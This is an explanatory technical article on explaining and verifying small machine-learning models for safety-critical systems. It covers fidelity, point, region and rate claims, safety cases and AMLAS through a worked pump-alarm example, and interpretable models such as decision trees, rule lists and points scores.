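# Explaining small machine-learning models to predict their behaviour in safety-critical systems

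## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

A machine-learning model is a function whose details come from data. An engineer chooses its general form, such as a list of rules or a network of simple arithmetic units, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside that form (the parameters) until the outputs fit a set of examples. In most safety-critical uses the parameters then stay fixed and the same input always gives the same output, so anyone can find out what the model does with a given input by running it. But someone certifying a model for a braking system or an infusion pump also needs to know what it will do with many important inputs that nobody has run. One way to find out is to explain the model and use the explanation to predict its outputs, though these predictions can be right or wrong.

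The approach is most likely to work with small models, which have few enough parts for a person to read in full or for a solver (a program that searches for inputs that break a stated property) to check exhaustively. The largest model a person can read and the largest a solver can check differ greatly in size.

### Written software and learned software

Conventional safety software is predictable because engineers write down what it must do before they program it. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual life cycle: engineers define requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and test the parts as they join them. They refine the safety requirements at every stage, and verification gives assurance that the system meets them. An assessor who wants to know what the program does when a sensor fails can look up the requirement,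 trace it to the code and read the test.

Learning from data removes the middle of that chain. The requirement may still exist ("detect pedestrians"), but nobody breaks it down into steps, and no single number in the network corresponds to part of it. Developers train the model on data they consider representative, measure its performance, such as the number of false alarms, and repeat until they are satisfied. McDermid and colleagues point out that such models are useful because they generalise: an autonomous vehicle can recognise pedestrians in situations absent from its training data. This also makes the models hard to assess, because no document states what they do in those situations. In 2021, McDermid and colleagues found no basis for assurance in the standards of the time and thought assurance of learned models was unlikely ever to be as rigorous as conventional practice. The European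 aviation regulator has since built its approach around "learning assurance", planned checks on data, training and verification that justify confidence in a learned model.

### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is its own explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example with three rules, which the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in American courts that uses more than 130 factors.

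A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The model stays unreadable. Many post-hoc explanations are attributions, which give each part of the input a share of the output. For example, the method LIME varies a single input slightly, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula to the responses. For images, the attribution is often a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence. Rudin shows saliency maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same. A person with only these maps could not tell which label the network would choose.

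Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single output. Rudin's three rules serve as both, since the list describes every case and shows which rule applied to a particular person. LIME is local because its formula applies only near the input it started from, and it may not hold even there.

The kind of explanation a person needs depends on who they are and why they want it. McDermid and colleagues list eight audiences: people whom a prediction affects, end users, expert users such as clinicians, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. They also list six purposes: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. A borrower challenging a loan refusal needs a local explanation after the decision. A regulator deciding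 whether to approve a system needs a global explanation before anyone uses it, for confidence and compliance, and certification depends on this explanation.

Their worked example compares two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. On 231 patient admissions, the two were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but an attribution method called DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in one network and noticeably more in the other. This difference gives a regulator good reason to question the developer, but it is far from enough to predict what either network will output for the next patient.

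### Fidelity and persuasion

Fidelity is how often, and where, an explanation agrees with what the model computes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it for explanations that are themselves simple models. Let B be the model, E the explanation and p the distribution from which the inputs x come. The relative error is

L(E, B) = the average, over x drawn from p, of ℓ(E(x), B(x)),

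where ℓ can be 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ. Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). The formula captures how often the two agree and loses sight of where. An explanation with 98% fidelity may fail on a scattered 2% of cases, or on every case of one rare and dangerous kind.

An explanation with perfect fidelity in this sense can still mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani show with a toy case. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is zero or more, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is zero or more. Their outputs always match on the data, but the explanation uses the wrong input. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the explanation outputs 1 and the model outputs 0. If the inputs were readings from two sensors that normally agree, the explanation could predict the wrong output when one of them failed.

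Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. This is consistent with the toy case, because Rudin means agreement over all possible inputs, whereas the formula averages over the inputs that occur in the data. Certification needs something closer to Rudin's sense, because accidents tend to involve unusual inputs. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, add that in general one can find disagreements between the explanation and the model only by probing the model, which limits how well a post-hoc explanation can predict decisions beyond the instances already seen. If the model is small enough to check exhaustively, a solver can do the probing.

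A bad explanation can still convince people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper suggests that giving a judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often score plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words people would highlight. An explanation can score well on this measure even if the model did not use those words.

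Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a high-fidelity explanation could mislead law students into trusting a model. Their model made bail decisions using race and gender, which the students had said it should not use. One explanation left out race and gender, used prior jail terms and missed court dates instead, and still had 98.2% fidelity on held-out cases. Of the students who saw the actual model, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw this explanation instead. Another explanation, with 98.9% fidelity, did mention race and gender, and 10% of its readers trusted the model. The percentages are rough because only 41 students took part across four groups, but the small sample alone can't explain so wide a gap. All the students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational.

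Simulatability is a more direct test. It measures how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's output on a new input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the person sees a new input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an explanation of one case and predicts the output after the input is changed. People may succeed at either task partly because they already know the subject. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore counts only the improvement in accuracy over a predictor without the explanation, and uses a second model in place of a person. Asking people whether they like an explanation is no substitute for such a test. In the experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users' ratings of explanation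 quality did not appear to predict whether the explanations helped them.

### Point, region and rate claims

"Predicting the model" can mean three different things, which Rudin's three rules illustrate. A point claim concerns one input, for example that a man of 19 with no record will get the output "arrest". A region claim concerns every input in a stated range, for example that anyone with more than three prior offences will get that output, whatever their age or sex. A rate claim concerns how often the model errs in service, for example that at most a certain number of every hundred arrest predictions will be wrong. Anyone who can read the rules can make the point claim and the region claim with certainty. They can't derive the rate claim from the rules, because the error rate depends on what people and police do, which the rules don't describe.

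Correctly predicting a model's output at individual points does not guarantee correct predictions across a region. McDermid and colleagues note that some image-recognition systems misclassify an object after noise too faint for a human to see is added. A prediction that is correct for one photograph can therefore be wrong for another that looks identical. A low error rate does not rule out this weakness. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that networks with it still do well on fresh test data drawn from the same source as the training data. The average error can be low even when the error across a whole region is high, provided that the test data rarely fall there.

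Knowing a region is not enough to determine the error rate. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. In the records, these patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who gets that treatment, asthma would still lower the predicted risk, so a region claim to that effect would remain true. But the error rate would change because the patients' care had changed.

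A claim about a region of inputs implies something about each point in it, but often not much. For example, a proof that a steering controller never commands more than ten degrees doesn't show which angle it will command on a given bend.

Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as a rate, so their figure of 98.2% does not support a firm claim about the next defendant. It also does not support the false region claim that race makes no difference to the output.

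The three claims need different evidence. A person can establish a region claim by reading the model if it is simple enough. Otherwise, the claim needs formal verification, a mathematical proof that the outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a range. The most important range is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the model has to work. Rate claims need statistics from tests or service. A safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, may draw on all three claims.

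### How small is small

The table lists four sizes in order. The network figures come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of an annual contest between verification tools. The other figures come from arithmetic.

| Model | Size | Can a person read it? | Can a solver check it exhaustively? |
|---|---|---|---|
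| Points score with five yes/no terms | 32 possible inputs | Yes, at a glance | Yes; so can a person with a pencil |
| Decision tree with 20 leaves | 19 yes/no tests | One path easily, the whole with effort | Yes, leaf by leaf |
| Network with 300 neurons | About 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | No | Often, for a stated property |
| Vision network | 3.6 million parameters, 9,408 inputs | No | At best, close to single images |

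A points score adds a few whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the output. Lipton notes that trees have two kinds of simulatability, because the time to follow one path grows much more slowly than the tree. In a balanced tree with 20 leaves, a point claim takes at most five questions, but a region claim may require all 20 leaves.

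Somewhere above this rung, models become too large for people to predict by reading them. Rudin cites the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. With the model on paper they can handle more, but more slowly. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, timed people as they checked whether an output followed from a set of rules. The rules were two, six or ten lines long and described the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge could not help. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms did. A tree with 20 leaves, written as one rule per leaf, is twice as long as the longest set of rules they tested.

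Besides length, the shape of a decision boundary can make a tree hard to understand. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary along the diagonal y = x. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase of rules, which are as uninformative to a reader as the weights of a network. Lipton concludes more generally that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

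A network with 300 neurons is too large for a person to read. If the neurons are arranged in six layers of fifty, with five inputs and five outputs, the network has 13,305 parameters, which fits the size that Ladner and colleagues list for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If each neuron is either off or passes on a weighted sum, as is common, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. No computer could list them all, but solvers succeed because they can rule out enormous groups of patterns at once.

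It is harder to say where exhaustive checking stops being possible, and the number of parameters is a poor guide. The 2026 competition included networks with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. It also included two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs, whose designers had made them shallow and narrow because that type of network is so hard to verify. Each problem involving these classifiers was to determine whether changing the pixel values of a single picture by at most 1/255 each, one step on the usual brightness scale, could alter the answer. The result covers that picture and variants that look almost identical. It does not cover the road in rain, because nobody knows how to express "every image of a wet road" as a range of pixel values. Another set of problems in the competition avoids this difficulty by attaching an image generator to the network,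 so that the inputs become the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The proof then holds for the images that the generator can produce.

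## Stating the task and the claim to be certified

Before anyone can prove or test that a model is safe, someone has to write down what it should do. Engineers start with the harm the whole system could cause, then narrow the statement step by step until they have a property they can check on the model's inputs and outputs.

In an invented example, a small model serves as the alarm on an industrial pump that moves hot liquid. It reads the pump's temperature T, between 20 and 120 °C, and its vibration V, between 0 and 20 mm/s. It outputs either "trip", which stops the pump, or "run".

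### From hazard to testable property

The hazard is that an overloaded pump keeps running until a seal bursts and sprays hot liquid at people nearby. Engineers judge how likely and how severe this is, and set a system-level safety requirement that the pump must stop before an overload can burst the seal.

They then decide how much of that requirement falls to the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) advises engineers to take the system's other protections into account. A mechanical switch that cut the power to an overheated pump would reduce what the model has to guarantee. So would an operator watching the gauges, although people tend to rely too much on automatic alarms. This pump has neither, so the model must trip whenever the pump is overloaded. The requirement would be the same for a hand-written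 alarm program.

The engineers also state the operational design domain, which includes the ranges of T and V and conditions that the two readings don't show, such as the type of pump, the liquid and the position of the sensors. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes this limit in its main claim, which is that the risk is acceptable while the system operates within its defined scope. At 130 °C the pump is outside the domain and the claims about the model no longer apply, so another part of the system has to stop the pump.

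Nobody can check "overloaded" on a model that receives only two numbers, so the requirement must be restated in terms that can be checked. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Their requirements for the model include drawing boxes around people that are at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits, and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. These numbers are easy to check, but they can miss part of the original purpose. An accuracy of 0.93, for example, doesn't show whether the people the model misses are a random mix or mostly children.

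For the pump, the engineers settle on three properties:

- Point claim: at T = 95, V = 8 it trips.
- Region claim: it trips whenever V exceeds 11.
- Rate claim: it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 real overloads.

To establish the point claim, an engineer runs the final version of the model once. The result holds until someone retrains the model.

The region claim covers 45% of the range of readings, including combinations that no pump may ever have produced, such as violent vibration at 20 °C. Testing at regular intervals could miss a failure between the test points. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network for predicting stopping distances that is safe at every tested value except three isolated ones. They advise gathering more data around those three to find where the unsafe conditions begin. The pump engineers need to read the whole model or prove the claim, unless the sensors report only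 in tenths of a unit. In that case, the region contains 90,090 possible pairs of readings, and a computer can run the model on all of them.

Even a proof covers only the sensor's readings, not the real vibration that causes the danger. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 mm/s, a real vibration of 11.3 may be read as 10.8, which the region claim does not cover. To guarantee a trip at every real vibration above 11, the engineers would have to prove that the model trips at every reading above 10.5.

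The rate claim requires records of real overloads, and statistics determines how many. It also requires a reliable way to decide afterwards whether an overload occurred. That method can matter as much as the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when the specialists labelled the scans through discussion instead of by majority vote.

The region claim is logical, so one exception would refute it, while the rate claim is probabilistic and allows some misses. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) accepts both kinds as properties for assurance. But an alarm that always trips would satisfy all three of the pump's claims and the pump would never run, so the engineers also need a limit on false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who rely on a single measure are likely to get a system that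 passes its acceptance criteria but behaves in ways they did not intend.

### Building the safety case

A safety case connects these claims to the evidence for them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as material that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from one to the other. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the whole case forms a tree with evidence at the ends of its branches. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows. In words, the pump's tree looks like this:

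- Main claim: within its operational design domain, the alarm stops the pump before an overload can burst the seal.
  - The requirements are right, so a model that meets them would control the hazard. Evidence: the hazard analysis and a review by pump engineers.
  - The model trips at T = 95, V = 8. Evidence: one run of the final version.
  - The model trips whenever V exceeds 11. Evidence: a complete reading of the model, or a formal proof.
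  - The model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 real overloads. Evidence: its results on overloads that the developers never saw.
  - The installed alarm behaves like the model that the engineers checked. Evidence: tests on the pump and measurements of sensor error.
  - Side condition: the alarm has no other way to fail. Evidence: an analysis of possible faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain in *Assurance 2.0* that the side condition makes the smaller claims imply the main claim, rather than only suggest that it is true. Anyone who doubts the main claim then has to doubt a particular line of the tree.

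An explanation can help assess the claim that the requirements are right, because it shows the pump engineers what the model has learned and lets them object. It can also help assess the region claim, but this depends on the model. If the model is a short decision tree, reading it is enough to determine whether the claim is true.

Suppose instead that the model is a network, and a separate method has produced this rule to explain it: trip if V exceeds 11, or if T exceeds 90 and V exceeds 7. The rule trips whenever V exceeds 11. To conclude that the network does too, the engineers must show that it agrees with the rule at every reading where V exceeds 11. This is the region claim again, so they can use the explanation to identify what to prove, but they still have to prove all of it.

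Bloomfield and Rushby call anything that would break an argument a defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For the pump, a single reading could do this, such as T = 30, V = 12 if the network output "run" there. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, but leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, the explanation might describe an earlier version of the network, or its fidelity might have been measured on everyday data with hardly any readings above 11.

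To judge how weak the evidence is, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. They give a popular measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Strong evidence scores close to 1, worthless evidence 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0.

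Suppose engineers pick 50 readings above 11 at random and the model trips at all of them. This was certain to happen if the region claim is true. If the claim is false because the model fails in 1% of the region, all 50 tests would still pass with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the weight is only about 0.25. A sound proof could not succeed if the claim were false, so its weight is 1, or slightly less to allow for mistakes in the proof software. The post-hoc rule has a weight close to 0, because the method that produced it would probably give the same rule whether the network failed in 1% of the region or nowhere. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer to grade such probabilities as low, medium or high.

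According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), when someone finds a defeater, the engineers must show that it is mistaken, fix the problem, or record it openly as a remaining doubt. If the network runs the pump at V = 12, they could retrain it, or add a hand-written rule that trips the pump above 11 whatever the network outputs. Either fix adds new claims and evidence to the case, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes. Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold for how much evidence is enough, so the people responsible for each system must choose one.

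### The six stages of AMLAS

The York guidance, AMLAS, divides this work into six stages. Each stage ends with a section of the safety case, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

| Stage | What developers do | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements fall to the model | Trip whenever the pump is overloaded |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into properties of the model and check that the original purpose survives | The three claims and a limit on false alarms |
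| 3. Data management | Set standards for the data and collect separate sets for training, internal tests and verification | Readings from the whole domain, with enough real overloads |
| 4. Model learning | Choose a type of model, train candidates and record the reasons for each choice | A tree or a small network |
| 5. Verification | Test or prove every requirement, independently of the developers | A proof for V above 11, unseen overloads for the rate |
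| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions | Stop the pump if a sensor fails or T leaves its range |

For the third stage, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts acute kidney failure. Its training patients were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too. Similarly, if nearly all the pump's overloads came from one factory, high overall accuracy could hide poor results at other factories.

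In the fourth stage, developers can choose a model that people can read. Hawkins and colleagues note that decision trees may suit problems with few inputs better than neural networks do, because clinicians can see the basis for each decision. But Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint", and developers may list it as a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome. For the pump, "the assessor must be able to find every reading above 11 at which the model fails to trip" would qualify, but "the model must be interpretable" would not.

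The method requires a lot of paperwork for a two-input alarm. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a model that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, the process produces 34 items of evidence. The argument for the model also assumes that the engineers gave it the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole system must justify. If seals start to burst at a vibration of 9, even a correct proof about readings above 11 does not cover the dangerous readings between 9 and 11.

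### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

AMLAS leaves developers to supply the argument about interpretability. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a template for it. The main claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and developers begin by asking why they need an interpretable model. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project where developers must explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one where no accident is acceptable. In the second case, developers may prioritise a model transparent enough for people to predict what it will do.

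Three claims support the main one:

- The method is right. It gives the type of explanation that the purpose calls for, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, so that this audience can understand it.

The pump's assessor and its operator may need different explanations. The assessor could use a map of all values of T and V with the trip region shaded. An operator whose pump has just stopped needs a message on the control panel, such as "vibration 12.3, limit 11". Even if that message is always correct, it could still be almost useless to the assessor, because it appears only after a trip and the dangerous cases are those where the alarm does not sound.

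Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that diagnoses retinal disease with two neural networks. The first turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map for each patient. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, because it is the system's structure itself.

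This is reasonable for a clinician checking one patient. But neither network has an explanation of its own, so nobody could predict which map a new scan will produce or which diagnosis will follow. The same system would fail the pattern if the audience were an assessor who wanted a region claim. The result therefore depends heavily on the purpose and audience that developers specify, and a developer could choose a purpose that is easy to meet. Ward and Habli left evaluating how well the pattern serves practitioners to future work.

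### Explanations as evidence in a healthcare case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) uses post-hoc explanations as evidence in part of a safety case. The model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The safety requirement is that the prediction be "timely", with no figure for how early or late it may come.

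They first compared several model types on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of the two groups. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They chose the network for its performance and accepted that they would have to explain it after training.

One explanation helped Jia and colleagues choose their training data. They suspected that including patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours made the model recommend removing it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom the two disagreed and the network trained without the group was right. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training record had helped or harmed the prediction for this patient. Three of the 15 most harmful records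 came from the suspect group, and more of the group's influential records harmed the prediction than helped it. They left the group out. A single test patient is weak evidence for a decision about a whole dataset, but it gives developers a reason to look at those records.

They also used DeepLIFT, the attribution method from the earlier ventilator comparison, to rank the inputs by average importance. Sedation level and the proportion of oxygen in the air supply ranked highest, as clinicians would expect, and age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Jia and colleagues prefer a ranking like this to extracted rules because clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules. But someone who learned that the pump's alarm depends 70% on vibration and 30% on temperature still wouldn't know whether it trips at T = 95, V = 8.

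To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues looked for small changes that would reverse a prediction. The model had classified a 78-year-old woman as not ready to come off the ventilator, and they generated three altered versions of her record that it classified as ready. Each differed from the original in at least five inputs, which they took as a sign of robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient can't establish the model's robustness in general. The evidence is incomplete even for her, because these three examples don't rule out a reversal with fewer than five changes.

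Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient, and that their own evidence would not justify using the model on patients. Clinical trials would often still be necessary. They add that an explanation only describes what a model does, so clinicians have to judge whether the model should do it.

### When nobody can write the full requirement

Jia and colleagues turned to explanations partly because they had no clear specification to check the model against. This is common, since people often use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't write down. The pump engineers know that vibration above 11 is dangerous, but below 11 the danger also depends on temperature, in a way nobody has managed to put into a formula. If they had the formula, they could program it instead of training a model.

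Developers often treat the missing part of the requirement as implicit in the data. Hawkins and colleagues understand the appeal but warn that this makes rare events, such as accidents, hard to assure. Lee and colleagues go further, arguing mainly about large generative models. They say that conventional safety cases assume a precise specification, whereas developers of AI systems discover what a system can do only after training it. The pump's alarm is far more stable because its parameters stay fixed, but its developers also discover only after training what it does below 11.

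An explanation may be the only practical way to find an error that the training and test records share. The rule extracted from the pump's network never trips the pump when vibration (V) is 7 or less, however hot the pump gets. An engineer who reads this rule will ask about a pump at 118 °C with a vibration of 3. Perhaps the records contain such pumps and none of their seals burst, because operators had already slowed them down. The asthma patients in the pneumonia data did well for a similar reason. A test set from the same records would count "run" as the correct output, so testing would not reveal the problem.

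However, discovering a rule does not prove it. The network might in fact trip at 118 °C and 3 mm/s, and then the fault worrying the engineers would be in the explanation. They can check this one reading by running the model, but they need exhaustive checks or a proof to know about every reading below 7 mm/s. Even a rule that describes the network perfectly may be wrong for the pump, and the engineers can judge that only if they know about pumps.

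Developers could also be tempted to copy the extracted rule into the requirement. If the rule is accurate, the model is certain to pass, because the requirement just describes the model. The second stage of AMLAS offers some protection, since Hawkins and colleagues ask domain experts to review the requirements against their original purpose, or developers to simulate a system that obeys them and see what happens.

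After such a review, the pump engineers might decide that the alarm must trip above 110 °C at any vibration level. They would add this as a new region claim, correct the data, retrain the network and try to prove the claim for the retrained network. The extracted rule would no longer count as evidence, because it describes the old network.

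## Choosing a model that can be read directly

The pump engineers could replace the network in their alarm with the rule they extracted from it. The rule proved nothing about the network, but if it were the alarm, reading it would be enough to establish the region claim, since its first condition trips the pump at every vibration above 11, whatever the temperature.

Models that people can read directly include decision trees, rule lists, points scores and additive models. Experts have written some of them by hand for decades, and newer methods learn them from data while keeping them short.

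### Trees and rule lists

Written as a decision tree, the alarm trips if V > 11; otherwise, it trips if T > 90 and V > 7. In all other cases the pump runs. At T = 95 and V = 8, the alarm trips because both parts of the second condition are true.

Most programs grow a tree from the top down. CART, a method from 1984, chooses the question that best separates overloads from normal running, repeats this within each group, and then cuts back branches that help little. It doesn't go back to improve an early choice. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that the resulting tree may be far from the best one, and that nobody can tell how far. Their algorithm, GOSDT, searches for the tree that minimises

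R = ℓ + λH,

where ℓ is the error on the training data, H is the number of leaves and λ is a penalty for each leaf. If ℓ is the share of records that the tree gets wrong and λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

There are too many possible trees to try them all, so GOSDT rules out large groups at once. The algorithm marks some leaves of a partly grown tree as finished, which makes their errors permanent. Even if further questions made the unfinished leaves perfect, R could not fall below the finished leaves' error plus λ times the current number of leaves. Suppose the best complete tree so far has four leaves and 5% error, so that R = 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. A partial tree has three leaves, and the finished ones account for 6.5% error. Its R can't fall below 0.065 + 0.03 = 0.095, so the algorithm discards it along with every tree that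 could grow from it. Once the algorithm has examined or discarded every tree, the best one it has found is certain to be optimal.

A rule list is a tree in the form of a chain. If the first rule applies, the model uses its answer, and if not, it tries the next. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule arrest model. CORELS minimises ℓ + λK, where K is the number of rules, and discards unfinished lists by the same reasoning. In the paper's tests, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

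The proof covers only the training data and the chosen objective, which can be badly wrong for a safety task. Angelino and colleagues show that every rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a share λ of the training records. Suppose only 1 in 500 of the pump's records is an overload. An alarm that never trips has an error of 0.002 and needs no rules, while any rule costs 0.01. The optimal alarm is therefore one that never trips. Lin and colleagues let developers choose other measures of error, such as

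½ × (missed overloads / all overloads + false alarms / all normal records).

The useless alarm has an error of 0.5 on this measure, so a rule that catches most overloads is easily worth its penalty.

Continuous readings make the search for the best tree harder. A thermometer that reports tenths of a degree between 20 and 120 °C allows 1,000 thresholds. Some programs save time by considering a threshold only between neighbouring records with different labels, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut reduced the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), optimal-tree methods of the time could handle thousands of records with tens of yes/no inputs in about ten minutes. The same paper shows that a full search can find a much smaller tree. On one classic dataset, GOSDT produced a tree with 9 leaves, while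 CART produced one with 16. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) sped up GOSDT by using guesses from a larger model made of many small trees.

### Points scores

A points score for the pump might be "trip if 0.05T + V > 14". Multiplied by 20, this gives one point for each degree and 20 for each mm/s, with a trip above 280. The score is as easy to read as the tree, but the region claim is false for it. At 20 °C the temperature adds only 1, so the alarm trips only when V exceeds 13. The failures continue up to 60 °C, where the temperature adds 3 and the alarm trips above 11, as it should. The point claim is also false, because T = 95 and V = 8 give 12.75, which is below the threshold of 14.

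The failures make up about 4.4% of the readings above 11, and 50 random tests in that region would miss all of them about one time in ten. A reader can find them by checking the coldest temperature.

Reading the model also suggests a repair. When V > 11, the total is always more than 0.05 × 20 + 11 = 12, so lowering the threshold from 14 to 12 satisfies both claims. The alarm would then trip over 57.5% of the range of readings, up from 47.5%, which probably means more false alarms. The engineers could instead replace the straight lines with steps, giving one point if V exceeds 7, another if V exceeds 11 and one if T exceeds 90, and trip the alarm at two or more points. This score gives the same output as the tree at every reading.

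To learn a score from data, Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + C₀ × (number of inputs that carry points),

where n is the number of records, s(xᵢ) is the total for record i, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part penalises a low total when the event happened and a high total when it didn't. The second part keeps the score short, with C₀ as the penalty for each input. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns a total into a predicted risk, so a total of 0 means 50%.

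Fitting ordinary decimal weights and then rounding them to whole numbers can distort a model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This drops three inputs and makes the other three weights equal.

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches the whole-number scores directly. It replaces the curved error surface with flat planes that touch it from below, looks for the best score on this simpler surface, and adds another plane at each whole-number candidate it finds. The planes give a lower limit on the error of any score. When the error of the best score found so far equals that limit, the score is optimal. On a hard artificial problem with 20 inputs, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached it in 234 minutes.

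FasterRisk usually takes minutes. It finds decimal weights that use only a few inputs, then collects alternatives that are almost as good but use different inputs. It tries many multipliers on each set of weights before rounding, and returns several scores for the developer to choose from.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves, one for each input, and adds up their heights. Explainable boosting machines, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package, also include some pairs of inputs. Their general form is

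g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for the pair of inputs i and j, which people can view as a coloured map. E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts. For a yes/no outcome, this is a probability p, and the function g converts it into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that the contributions can be added. Adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

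The training program builds each curve from many small decision trees. It cycles through the inputs many times, adding a tiny correction to each input's curve in turn. After fitting these curves, it looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors and keeps the most useful pairs. It also repeats the training on random subsets of the data, and the spread of the results shows which parts of a curve are uncertain. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) notes that curves built from trees consist of flat steps, so a person can read each one as a table.

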